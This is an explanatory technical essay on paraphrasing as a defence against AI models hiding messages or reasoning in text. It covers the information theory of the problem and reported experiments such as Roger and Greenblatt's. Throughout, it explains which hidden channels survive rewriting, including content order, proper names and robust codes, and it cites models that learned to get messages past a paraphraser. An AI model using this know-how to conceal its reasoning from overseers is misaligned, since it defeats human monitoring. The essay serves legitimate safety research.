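# Paraphrasing as a defence against hidden signals spread across a whole text

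## What rewriting defences do and where a hidden signal can sit

Paraphrasing is a proposed defence against AI systems that hide information in the text they write. A separate model that the developers trust rewrites the text before anyone acts on it. The idea is that a hidden message usually depends on exact wording, so rewording the text will break it. Researchers have proposed the defence both for messages between AI systems and for the reasoning a single system writes for its own use. How well it works depends largely on where in the text the information is hidden.

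Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. As Schulz explains in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a model can perform only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence for each token. For a long calculation, it therefore has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An overseer can read this text too, but would miss any information in it that only the model can make out.

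### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of hidden communication comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who posed the "prisoners' problem" in 1983 and published it the following year. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will pass on their letters only if he can read everything in them. He agrees to this because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners therefore insist on a way to check that each letter is genuine. As Simmons recounts in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, if each letter comes with *r* bits of authentication data, the prisoners can use *l* of those bits for a covert message and keep *r* − *l* bits of protection against forgery. The open letter does not change.

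*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes the puzzle as a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to consider what else the other's sensors might secretly transmit.

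A covert channel is a route of this kind, which passes information through a medium not meant to carry it. Steganography is the craft of using such a channel to hide a message in text that seems to contain none. Encryption, by contrast, hides a message's content but not its existence. The hidden message is called the payload, and its size is usually given in bits.

Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish a passive warden, who reads letters and raises the alarm if he finds a hidden message, from an active warden, who alters the letters to destroy any message hidden in them. As an example of an active warden, they describe a twentieth-century censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had disrupted a code without knowing it existed, and he learned of it only because the recipient was careless enough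 to ask.

A hidden message that cannot be detected can still be destroyed. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, gives conditions under which no efficient test can tell a text with a hidden message from an ordinary one. Meeting them defeats a passive warden, who only reads the text, but does not guarantee that the message survives an active warden, who can also change it. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a method for hiding messages without a shared secret that works against a passive warden but fails against one who can make as many small changes as the sender can.

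A language model may be both the sender and the receiver of a hidden signal. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish three behaviours. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has. In encoded reasoning, as they use the term, it works through a problem in a form people cannot read, without trying to make the text look innocent. In steganographic reasoning, which combines the two, the model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another. They state that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Other researchers use "encoded reasoning" more broadly, for any reasoning steps that a model can use but a reader of the text cannot see, whether or not the text looks normal. The broad sense is more useful here because a paraphraser faces the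 same task either way.

### How the defence works

Suppose a sender and a receiver have agreed that "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1. The sender writes a normal answer, choosing between the two words to spell out the message. A paraphraser then rewrites the answer without changing its meaning for an ordinary reader. It may use either word regardless of which one the sender chose, replace it with "sizeable", or restructure the sentence so that it needs no adjective. When the receiver looks for the agreed words, the choices between them no longer have anything to do with the message.

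Anderson and Petitcolas explain more generally why this works. They call texts with the same meaning an equivalence class, and a sender can hide information in the choice of which one to send. They use compression to limit how much that choice can carry. A lossless compressor must record the exact wording, while a lossy one can keep only the meaning, and the difference in compressed size is an upper limit on how much information the wording can hide. Paraphrasing is much like lossy compression followed by a new choice of words.

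The paraphraser must not preserve the hidden message. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, want it to be a weaker model than the one that wrote the text, too weak to decode the hidden information and reproduce it. In their tests, GPT-3.5 paraphrased GPT-4's text, and in most cases only a few bits of hidden information per answer survived. When a model writes text for its own use, the paraphrasing must happen before the model reads that text back, so Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing a long chain of thought at several points as it is written.

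"Paraphrasing" covers operations that differ in what they remove. Roger and Greenblatt tried two. Their plain paraphraser sees only the answer and is told to keep its meaning. Their context-aware paraphraser also sees the question, and keeps only what helps to answer it. If an answer about boiling eggs mentions in passing that the writer is 37, a plain paraphraser should keep the number because it is part of the text's meaning. A context-aware one should drop it, along with whatever it stood for. Summarising removes even more, since the rewriter also decides which points to keep. It can remove a signal hidden in minor details, but it can also lose details that somebody needed. The main points tend to stay, and so does anything that the choice of main points conveys.

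### Removing, discouraging and testing

Developers can put a paraphraser to three uses, and discussions of the defence often slide from one to another.

The most direct thing a rewriting defence can do is remove the hidden signal. The paraphraser rewrites every text before it reaches the reader, whether or not it looks suspicious, so if the rewriting destroys a hidden message, nobody finds out that it was there. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures hidden content by the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than a comparable reader who does not. Rewriting can close that gap by taking information away from the reader who knows the code, which is what people usually have in mind. It can also close the gap by putting the hidden content into plain words,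 so that both readers can use it. An overseer would much prefer the second outcome, but there is no particular reason to expect it from an ordinary paraphraser.

Paraphrasing can also be used to discourage hidden signals during training. A paraphraser that is not itself being trained rewrites the model's chain of thought before the model answers. Schulz argues that if the model drifts into a private dialect, the paraphraser will garble it, the answers will get worse, and training will push the model back towards language the paraphraser can follow. But the same pressure also rewards any encoding that survives paraphrasing, and Schulz cites experiments in which models trained against a paraphraser learned to get messages past it. One remedy Schulz suggests is to leave the paraphraser out of training and use it only once the model is deployed.

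That remedy can also serve as a test if the model's performance is compared before and after rewording, and this is the only one of the three uses that can detect a hidden signal. If the model does just as well with its reasoning reworded, it was probably not relying on the wording. Lanham and colleagues found that rephrasing the chain of thought made little difference to answers on mathematics and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt concluded from this that the models of 2023 were unlikely to be hiding reasoning steps in their chains of thought.

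Checking whether performance drops after paraphrasing is a limited test for hidden signals. Anwar and colleagues discuss a more elaborate version, which Anthropic has used on its own models, and their main objections also apply to the simple one. Performance may drop only because the paraphraser left out a legitimate step. An unchanged score is just as ambiguous, because the model may have nothing to hide or its hidden content may have survived the rewriting. The test can reveal only signals that the paraphraser can destroy, so treating a clean result as proof that no signal exists assumes that paraphrasing removes every kind.

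### Local, accumulated and sequence-level signals

The literature mostly classifies hiding methods by how the sender makes the text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) covers 148 methods and divides them into those that modify an existing text (its formatting, words or sentence structure) and those that have a language model generate a new one. It treats robustness as the message's ability to survive attacks such as substituting, deleting or inserting material. A paraphraser does all three at once, throughout the text. The survey's categories are less useful for predicting which signals survive paraphrasing than knowing how many places in the text carry the signal and whether it depends on wording at all.

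A *local signal* sits in a few identifiable words, phrases or formatting choices, such as two spaces after a full stop where the writer normally uses one, or the word "dead" in the telegram. Destroying those few features destroys the whole signal. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), an evaluation of defences against covert channels in language models, notes that a filter can eliminate a formatting channel by stripping out the designated characters, without changing the words.

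An *accumulated signal* is a slight bias across very many word choices. No single choice reveals it, so a reader has to add them up. For example, a writer who would normally pick the longer of two synonyms half the time might instead pick it 55% of the time. Over 100 choices, that gives 55 long words instead of the expected 50. The normal scatter (the standard deviation) is 5, so the excess could easily be luck. Over 1,600 choices, it gives 880 instead of 800, with a scatter of 20. That excess is four times the scatter, which chance alone would hardly ever produce. Anderson and Petitcolas describe an early relative of this method for pictures, the "Patchwork" algorithm, which hides a single bit by slightly changing the brightness of many pixel pairs chosen by a pseudorandom rule. Many watermarks in AI-generated text, statistical marks that let someone check later where a text came from, also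 depend on small biases like this.

Rewriting weakens an accumulated signal but may not remove it. Suppose a paraphraser redraws half of the 1,600 choices without bias and leaves the other half alone. The share of long words falls to 52.5%, and the excess shrinks to twice the scatter, which is weak evidence. If the text were four times as long and paraphrased in the same way, the excess would again be four times the scatter. Detection therefore depends on how thoroughly the paraphraser redraws the wording and how much text the reader can collect.

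Spreading a message out does not always protect it, however. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) study channels with no secret key, as when two parties are still trying to agree on one. In these channels, the number of errors a warden needs to destroy the message grows no faster than the square root of the carrier's length. If the carrier is a hundred times as long, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors, and so has to damage a smaller share of it. Spreading helps when the sender can prevent the warden from knowing which places matter.

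A *sequence-level signal* lies in what the sentences say, which of them the writer included, or the order in which they come. A guidebook page that recommends York, Bath and Durham could list them in six orders, so the choice of order can carry about 2.6 bits. If the writer could pick any three towns out of ten and list them in any order, there were 720 possibilities, or about 9.5 bits. If a paraphraser then replaces every word on the page except the names, the towns and their order stay the same, so all 9.5 bits remain.

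People describe both of these last two kinds as information "spread across the text", but paraphrasing affects them differently. An accumulated signal is made of wording, so a paraphraser that made every wording choice independently of the original would erase it, however many words it covered. A sequence-level signal survives even perfect rewording. To remove it, the rewriter has to change the order or the content, and so must judge which changes are harmless. Roger and Greenblatt concede that a weak paraphraser will often be unable to do this. If a strong model illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, a weaker one may not be able to find another that works. In code, it may suspect that the order of two function calls carries a message but not know whether the program would still work with the calls swapped.

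### Content that the warden has to leave alone

The idea of putting information where an active warden cannot change it is older than language models. Craver (1998), in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, called such a route a *supraliminal channel*, which the warden can see but cannot modify. Craver wanted to use it alongside an ordinary hidden channel so that two prisoners who had never agreed on a secret could communicate past a warden who tampers with their messages.

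Anderson and Petitcolas illustrate the idea with a short story that hides a message in the places it mentions and the order in which they appear. An author can tie the plot so closely to real features of those towns that moving a scene would mean rewriting the whole story. *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, by Craver, Li and Yu, gives an even simpler case, in which the subject of an image carries a very short message. If the image shows a horse, the warden cannot change that by adding noise.

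Like the warden in the prisoners' problem, a paraphraser is limited in how much it can change by a constraint outside its control. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a warden who would violate a prisoner's rights if he distorted the letters too much without evidence. A paraphraser is instructed to keep the meaning, so whatever it has to preserve is a supraliminal channel. Context-aware paraphrasing and summarising narrow that channel by letting the rewriter discard more, but they cannot close it entirely while the text still has to be useful to somebody.

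Channels that use the meaning of the content help an overseer in two ways, because they carry little information and anyone can read the content, even if its significance is not always obvious. *A supraliminal channel in a videoconferencing application* (Craver, Li and colleagues, 2008) describes such channels as low-bitrate as well as robust. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a warmer or colder tone depending on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries were not supposed to mention. The trained model and an untrained copy that had not been told about the scheme both predicted the loan decisions from those summaries with 88% accuracy.

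## What theory says rewriting can and cannot remove

In information theory, a noisy channel is anything that may alter a message between sender and reader. A paraphraser is an unusual noisy channel because it alters the message deliberately but must preserve its meaning. An ideal paraphraser would therefore erase any hidden signal carried only by the wording, but could not remove one carried by the meaning.

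### Meaning and wording

The calculation starts from entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which text a writer produced. If 32 texts are equally likely, the entropy is 5 bits, and nobody can hide more than 5 bits in the choice among them.

Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, build a theory of meaning on synonyms. In their model, each meaning has its own class of expressions, such as "happy", "joyful" and "joyous". The classes do not overlap, so anyone who has the text also has its meaning, and the entropy of the text splits into two parts:

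H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

The last term is the uncertainty about the wording that remains once the meaning is known. If a writer chooses among four meanings and can express each in eight ways, all equally likely, the total entropy is 5 bits, with 2 bits from the meaning and 3 from the wording.

Real language doesn't separate neatly into meaning and wording, since "joyful" doesn't mean exactly the same as "happy" and some sentences have two meanings. The split still works if "meaning" stands for whatever the rewriter preserves and "wording" for whatever it chooses afresh.

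The other ingredient is the data-processing inequality, which is the rule that processing a text cannot add information about something the processor knows only through that text. Call the payload M, the original text X, its meaning S and the rewritten text Y, and write I(M;Y) for the number of bits that Y reveals about M to a reader who holds the key. The rule gives I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;X). An ideal paraphraser takes the meaning from X and then words it without looking at X again. Anything Y reveals about the payload must therefore come through S, so I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;S). But Y still has the meaning S, so the reader can recover S and learn everything it reveals. The two quantities are therefore equal:

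I(M;Y) = I(M;S)

The paraphraser erases only the part of the payload carried by the wording, which is at most H(wording | meaning). In the example with 32 texts, a sender could encode 5 bits, and 2 would survive paraphrasing.

Five points that could come in any order have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so their order can carry about 6.9 bits of a hidden signal. All of those bits survive if the paraphraser keeps the order. If it shuffles the points at random or sorts them alphabetically, the order belongs to the second term and none of the bits survive. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) puts the entropy of realistic text at about one bit per word. A 300-word answer would then have about 300 bits, and the order of five points would account for about 2% of them.

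A real paraphraser works from the original wording and keeps some of it. The amount of information that survives is therefore between I(M;S) and I(M;X), and can only be determined by measurement.

Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, model hiding and rewriting as a game, following a classical theory by Moulin and O'Sullivan. The sender chooses a way to hide messages, and the attacker responds with the most damaging rewriting allowed by two limits, one on changes to the symbols and one on changes to the meaning. The capacity is the rate at which messages still get through. If no change to the meaning is allowed, the attacker can only replace a text with another that has the same meaning. This cannot damage the message, because the sender in their model hides it in the meaning and chooses the wording at random.

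Hiding in the meaning is more robust, but Huo and Xiang prove that it never has a higher capacity than hiding in the exact symbols, in a like-for-like comparison with no tolerance for changed meaning. This is because grouping texts by meaning leaves the sender fewer alternatives. The capacity figures also depend on the attacker damaging each symbol separately. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) recovers the classical result under the same restriction, with a limit on the average damage. A paraphraser that recasts whole sentences does not change each symbol separately, so these capacities are only a rough guide to how much hidden information would survive it.

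### How much text an accumulated signal needs

A real paraphraser leaves part of an accumulated signal in place, and a reader may still detect it if the text is long enough. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the length needed, derived for a watermark that makes a model favour certain words.

Suppose that a fraction γ of word choices would count as marked by chance. In a text of T tokens, the reader expects γT marked ones, with a normal scatter of √(γ(1 − γ)T). If the text has γT(1 + ε) instead, the excess is εγT. Dividing the excess by the scatter gives the detection score z:

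z = ε √(γT / (1 − γ))

Solving for the length gives:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

A score of 4 is strong evidence, since only about one in 30,000 unmarked texts reaches it by chance. If γ is 0.25 and ε is 0.5, 37.5% of the choices are marked instead of 25%, and the reader needs 192 tokens to reach a score of 4. With the same γ and an ε of 0.1, 27.5% are marked and the reader needs 4,800 tokens. A bias one-fifth as strong requires 25 times as much text because the required length is inversely proportional to the square of ε.

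A paraphraser that redraws 80% of the choices at random would leave only a fifth of the original bias. A 192-token answer that used to score 4 would then score 0.8, which is too low to be evidence of a signal. But someone who collected 25 such answers, all with the same bias, could pool them and get back to a score of 4. Paraphrasing therefore protects a single answer much better than a long series of them.

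Redrawing 90% of the choices would raise the number of tokens a detector needs to 19,200, and only redrawing all of them would make the signal undetectable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues expect ordinary paraphrasing to dilute the signal, so that detection takes more text, but not to remove it, because rewriters tend to reuse phrases and long words from the original.

### Repetition and error correction

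Detecting a bias requires answering only one yes-or-no question. The sender of a message has to transmit particular bits reliably, and the simplest way to do this over a noisy channel is to repeat them.

If each choice is between two equally likely synonyms, the same paraphraser redraws 80% of the choices and half of those land on the original word again, so it flips 40% of them. A single choice is therefore a poor guide to what the sender wrote. But if the sender repeats one bit over 101 choices and the reader takes the majority, about 40 copies flip on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The reader gets the bit wrong only if at least 51 flip, which happens about 2% of the time. With 11 copies, the majority would be wrong about 25% of the time.

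Repetition is an inefficient way to encode a message. Channel capacity is the most information that can pass reliably through a process that damages the message. When the paraphraser flips 40% of the choices, capacity is about 0.029 bits per choice, or 2.9 bits for every 101 choices. Better error-correcting codes get closer to that limit over long texts by making each bit of the message affect many symbols. The reader looks for the valid message whose encoding best fits the damaged text. If the paraphraser flipped 49% of the choices instead, the flip rate would be ten times closer to 50%, which is pure guessing. Capacity would fall to about a hundredth, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from 50%, and the same square relationship applies to detection.

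Majority voting works only if the errors are largely independent. A paraphraser might turn every "big" into "large". The reader would then see "large" 101 times whichever bit the sender had chosen, and a thousand copies would not help. Even a correlation of just 0.1 between the errors in any two copies makes the 101 copies only about as useful as nine independent ones, and the majority is then wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

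Insertions and deletions cause a different problem because they shift every later symbol. If the sender writes 01010101 and the paraphraser deletes the first symbol, the reader sees 1010101, in which every symbol is wrong for its position. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrasing among the changes that destroy alignment in this way.

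Many methods of hiding messages in generated text are even more fragile. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *STEAD* that the reader has to reconstruct the model's predictions from the preceding words, so one altered word can corrupt the rest of the message. Their method uses repetition and looks for displaced symbols in neighbouring positions, but its guarantee holds only while substitutions, insertions and deletions each stay below a set share of the text.

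A detector can also search for the lost alignment between an edited text and the secret random sequence used to watermark it. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) compare stretches of the text with stretches of the sequence and look for the best match, allowing for insertions and deletions. With two language models, they reliably detected the watermark in 35 tokens after randomly editing 40–50% of them. The watermark was less robust when they paraphrased a third model's answers to ordinary instructions, which already had lower entropy. Scattered random edits are a milder test than a paraphrase, which can change a whole sentence at once.

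### Pseudorandom codes

Repeated patterns are risky for a sender because a warden may notice them. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced codes that avoid this risk. No efficient test can tell their encoded strings from random ones without the key, however many strings it examines. A reader who has the key can recognise an encoded string even after considerable damage, and will almost never mistake an unrelated string for one.

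These two properties pull against each other, since error correction needs structure and a random string has none. Christ and Gunn's solution is to make the structure hard to find. The key is a list of small groups of positions scattered through the string. Before any damage, and leaving aside a little noise that the encoder adds, the bits in each group sum to an even number. In an unrelated string, about half the groups do so by chance. If a rewriter flips a fraction p of the bits at random, a group of t positions has an even sum with probability

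½ + ½(1 − 2p)^t

With groups of three and 20% of the bits flipped, 60.8% of the groups still have an even sum, and by the detection formula a reader needs about 340 groups to reach a score of 4. With 40% flipped, only 50.4% of the groups have an even sum, and the reader needs 250,000. The reader again adds up a slight bias, but over secret groups of symbols, so a warden who counts individual words finds nothing unusual.

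Small groups survive damage better, but they are easier to find. Christ, Golowich and colleagues point out that if an image watermark uses groups of three, an attacker can recover its key by trying every possible group. To make the groups harder to find, Christ and Gunn let them grow slowly with the length of the string.

Their guarantees cover two kinds of damage:

- **Substitutions:** for any fixed rate below one half, there is a code that survives every pattern of substitutions up to that rate, provided that whoever makes them does not have the key.
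- **Deletions:** for any fixed rate of random deletions below 100%, together with random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50%, there is a code that survives both.

Both guarantees rest on the assumption that certain problems about noisy codes are hard for computers to solve.

Handling deletions takes an extra step, in which each bit of the code determines whether a long block of random bits has more ones or more zeros. A random block of 10,000 bits typically has around 100 more of one than the other. Random deletions fall fairly evenly over the blocks, so the reader can cut the shortened string into equal pieces and still find most of each block roughly where it should be. Deleting a whole paragraph from one place would disrupt this alignment.

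Christ and Gunn hide such a code in text by putting it in place of the random numbers a language model uses to pick among likely next words. The output then looks like the model's ordinary output. The code has no influence where the model is certain of the next word, so the text needs enough entropy. The text must also not repeat itself too much if the code is to survive deletions. The same method can carry a hidden message as well as a watermark, with a guarantee against random substitutions. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) adds that any watermark that is both undetectable and robust must involve some form of pseudorandom code.

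To remove a signal hidden with a pseudorandom code, a warden has to damage a fixed share of the text, however long the text is. In the keyless channels that Li and Craver studied, a warden could do this by damaging a share that shrank as the text got longer.

Worst-case insertions and deletions have been harder to handle. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) gives a code that survives a fixed share of them, but it needs an alphabet that grows with the security level. Christ, Golowich and colleagues explain that a watermark built on it needs more entropy per word than realistic text has. Their own binary code tolerates a fixed share of edits, even from an editor who has the key, but it depends on a new and largely untested conjecture. Huang and colleagues avoid that conjecture and let the encoding key be public. The number of edits their binary codes tolerate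 grows more slowly than the text, for example from 100 in 10,000 symbols to 1,000 in a million.

"A fixed share" can also be very small. The watermark that Christ, Golowich and colleagues describe is guaranteed to survive a share of edits that grows roughly with the seventh power of the entropy per token. At half a bit per token, the seventh power is about 0.008. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies this figure, so 0.008 is not a prediction of the share. Still, the theorem does not guarantee that the watermark survives when a paraphraser changes half the words. These results show that a secret key and a good code can protect a signal in the wording against many kinds of partial rewriting, but not that a language model could learn to use such a code by itself.

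### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. They prove that, under two assumptions, no strong watermark can exist, even if the detector's key is secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme is in use.

The attack depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can tell whether an edited text answers the prompt at least as well as the previous version. The second is that the attacker can make random edits that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these edits can turn any good answer into any other. The attacker makes an edit, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats.

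After enough steps, the resulting text no longer depends on where the process started, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards does not depend on its original order. It is therefore also independent of the watermark's key, so a detector will flag it no more often than it flags unmarked text. If the detector has a false positive rate of 10% and half of all edits preserve quality, the simpler version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about 45%. A fuller version raises this to close to 90%, the highest possible rate against such a detector.

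Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on three text watermarks, using a small model to replace short spans of 200-token news passages. The average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. GPT-4 judged the rewritten passages only slightly worse than the originals.

Both assumptions are doubtful in practice. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them repeatedly, and asked language models which of the two the result had come from. Even after as many as 1,000 single-word edits or 100 whole-document edits, the text could still be traced to its original, and the models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests. Automated judges of quality were also unreliable, and the best matched human judgements only about 77% of the time. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, but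 only about 10% of the time once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

The test of origins is more worrying for a paraphrasing defence than the low rate of removal. Rewriting can remove a watermark long before it hides which answer the text came from, as it did in about a quarter of these attacks. But if a reader who knows two candidate answers in advance can always tell which one a text began as, a sender can choose between them to convey one bit that survives all the rewriting.

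### Why both results are true

The theorems about codes and the theorem about strong watermarks assume a rewriter with different amounts of freedom. Zhang and colleagues stress that their attacker need not preserve the meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, another essay that would get the same grade is good enough. They leave open whether a watermark could survive an attacker who must stay within a certain distance of the original text. Christ, Golowich and colleagues accept that no watermark can withstand every attacker, since a capable one could write its own answer, so they promise robustness only to a limited number of edits.

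A meaning-preserving paraphraser fits neither description, because it can change far more words than the codes can tolerate but must keep the content. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning in a single edit, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word.

| What the rewriter may do | Signal in the wording | Signal in the meaning or order |
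|---|---|---|
| Change a limited share of the words | Can survive with a suitable code | Usually survives |
| Change all the wording, but keep the meaning and order | Disappears if the new wording does not depend on the old | Survives in full |
| Substitute any text of equal quality | Disappears once the text has forgotten its origin | Disappears as well |

How much a paraphrase can change depends on what the text is for. If any good essay will do, a trusted model can write one from scratch, but then there was little reason to ask the untrusted model. A paraphrase of a chain of thought can change less. If one step works out that 17 × 23 = 391, every acceptable rewrite has to keep the 391, because the next step uses it. The model can't hide a signal in that number, though, because only one answer is correct. A long plan or argument is harder to protect, because the model could have made many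 equally good choices of content, and the paraphrase has to keep the ones it made for the text to stay useful.

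## Measuring how many hidden bits survive a paraphrase

In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured how much hidden information gets past a real paraphraser. They concluded that paraphrasing could limit it to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Later discussions of the defence start from their results.

They first showed that a few hidden bits can improve a model's performance. They trained versions of GPT-3.5 to tell users what they wanted to hear on political questions. To do this, a model had to work out each user's politics from an awkwardly worded biography, through an intermediate step with 18 possible results. Models that answered directly matched the user's views 54% of the time. Models that had learned to record the intermediate result in an innocuous part of the answer, where they could use it later, matched them 80% of the time. Recording one of 18 results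 takes only 4.2 bits. However, in two of the six training runs, the model didn't learn to do this reliably.

### The 2023 experiment

Models in 2023 showed no sign of hiding reasoning on their own, so Roger and Greenblatt wrote the hiding schemes themselves. If their schemes were at least as good as any a model could devise, the number of hidden bits that survived paraphrasing would be an upper limit on how many a model could get past it.

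In each trial, an encoder received a question and a random string of bits, and wrote an answer with the bits hidden in it. A paraphraser rewrote the answer. A decoder that knew the encoder's method and could see the question then tried to recover the bits from the rewritten text. A judge compared the answers with reference answers, both before and after rewriting. Answer quality mattered because training would eliminate an encoder that wrote bad answers, and nobody would use a paraphraser that spoiled good ones.

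GPT-4 wrote most of the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. The questions came from two collections. AlpacaEval is a varied set of instructions, many of them open-ended, from which Roger and Greenblatt took 256 at random. AQuA-RAT consists of mathematics problems that call for step-by-step working, and they used 254 of those. They tried six schemes of three types:

- **Fixed choices:** the encoder picked one of a set of stock phrases or details and put it at the start of the answer.
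- **Free-form hiding:** the model received a 30-bit message and had to work it into the answer as it saw fit.
- **Adapted watermarks:** the encoder slightly favoured certain words throughout the answer, with the message determining which ones.

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after finalizing the model whose text it would rewrite, so they ruled out schemes that exploited the quirks of one particular paraphraser. They used GPT-3.5 with a short instruction rather than training a paraphraser themselves.

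Roger and Greenblatt's upper limit holds only if a model could not devise better schemes than theirs. Their schemes had some advantages over a model working alone, including secret keys agreed in advance and programs too long for a model to carry out internally. But Roger and Greenblatt accept that an advanced model, after long training, might discover irregularities in language that no human designer would think of using.

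### From recovered messages to bits

To turn the results into bits, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. Call that share f and the length of the message n. They assumed that in all other cases the paraphraser had scrambled the message completely, making every wrong message equally likely. The capacity is then

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2^n − 1)/(1 − f))

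Together, the two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains after decoding. Suppose the decoder recovers a 30-bit message 5% of the time. The first term is 0.22 bits and the second is 28.57, and subtracting both from 30 leaves about 1.2 bits. A 4-bit message that the decoder recovers half the time transmits about 1.0 bit.

This formula treats a message with one wrong bit as a total loss, so it can greatly understate how much a decoder learns. If each bit of a 30-bit message had an independent 80% chance of arriving intact, the whole message would arrive intact about once in 800 attempts, and the formula would give a capacity of 0.02 bits. Counting each bit as a separate channel would give 8.3 bits, because it includes the information in partly correct messages.

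Roger and Greenblatt knew that their formula could underestimate capacity, so they checked it against two alternatives on the mathematics problems. One was the bit-by-bit count, C = n − ΣH₂(fᵢ), where fᵢ is how often bit i flips and H₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. This count is too low when messages arrive either whole or as noise. If a 30-bit message arrives whole 5% of the time and as noise otherwise, each bit is right 52.5% of the time, and the count gives 0.05 bits instead of 1.2. The other alternative groups the results by how many bits flipped. It gave the highest figures, mostly because it fits chance patterns in a small sample. Roger and Greenblatt found that their conclusions did not depend on which estimate they used.

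### What got through

Before paraphrasing, several schemes could hide multiple bits in an answer without noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer. Only the free-form schemes, which also damaged the answers most, carried more than 1 bit.

The headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is converted from those 2 bits. GPT-3.5's mathematics answers averaged 748 bytes, which gives 2.7 bits per kilobyte. GPT-4's averaged 1,120 bytes, which would give 1.8. For comparison, answers to AlpacaEval questions from Llama 2, the open model that Roger and Greenblatt used for the watermarks, had an average entropy of 783 bits, including both wording and meaning. Two bits would be about a quarter of 1% of that.

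On AlpacaEval, paraphrasing cut the quality scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8%. On AQuA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. That gap matters because a weak paraphraser might write its own answer instead of rewording the strong model's. Roger and Greenblatt tested this by replacing GPT-4's reasoning in other ways. They deleted it and kept only the final answer, put the same stock reasoning before every answer, or had GPT-3.5 write new reasoning, with or without GPT-4's answer as a hint. All of these scored worse than paraphrasing, which kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage.

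The scores reflect how good the reasoning looked to the judge, not whether the final answer was correct. In one published example, the original answer gives the product of 1/52 and 1/4 as 1/20, and the paraphrase corrects this to 1/208. A paraphraser that corrects mistakes like this would also destroy a signal hidden in deliberate errors, but it is no longer just rewording the text.

As a second defence, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 score how suspicious each answer looked, and they penalised the most suspicious ones. This ruled out the most blatant free-form schemes. But when they let an encoder check its own answers and replace any that looked suspicious with innocent ones, it still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser, with no suspicion penalty and little loss of quality.

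They explain this with a simple model. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each independently detect a hidden n-bit message with probability q. The message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q). With a 30-bit message that each detects 90% of the time, 2.7 bits still get through on average. When the message is long, even an occasional miss by the paraphraser lets many bits through.

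### Did the study test only local signals?

Zhou and May (2026) argue in *Conceptual Steganography* that paraphrasing defences assume hidden messages sit in surface words. They report that signals in the content of reasoning survive an ordinary paraphrase better than signals in the wording. These results don't show that Roger and Greenblatt tested only messages in a few particular words.

The two adapted watermarks were accumulated signals, spread in small biases over the whole answer, and both fell below 1 bit after paraphrasing. The signals that survived best were local. In one published example, a free-form scheme hid its message in the name of a town in a children's story, and the paraphrase repeated the name letter for letter. A paraphraser has much less reason to change a proper name than an ordinary word.

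The watermark result is limited to short answers written by Llama 2. The watermarks needed the probability of each possible next word, which OpenAI's models did not provide. Llama 2's answers averaged about 1,300 characters on AlpacaEval and 800 on AQuA-RAT, or roughly 300 and 200 tokens. An accumulated signal gets stronger with length, so it should do worst in short answers.

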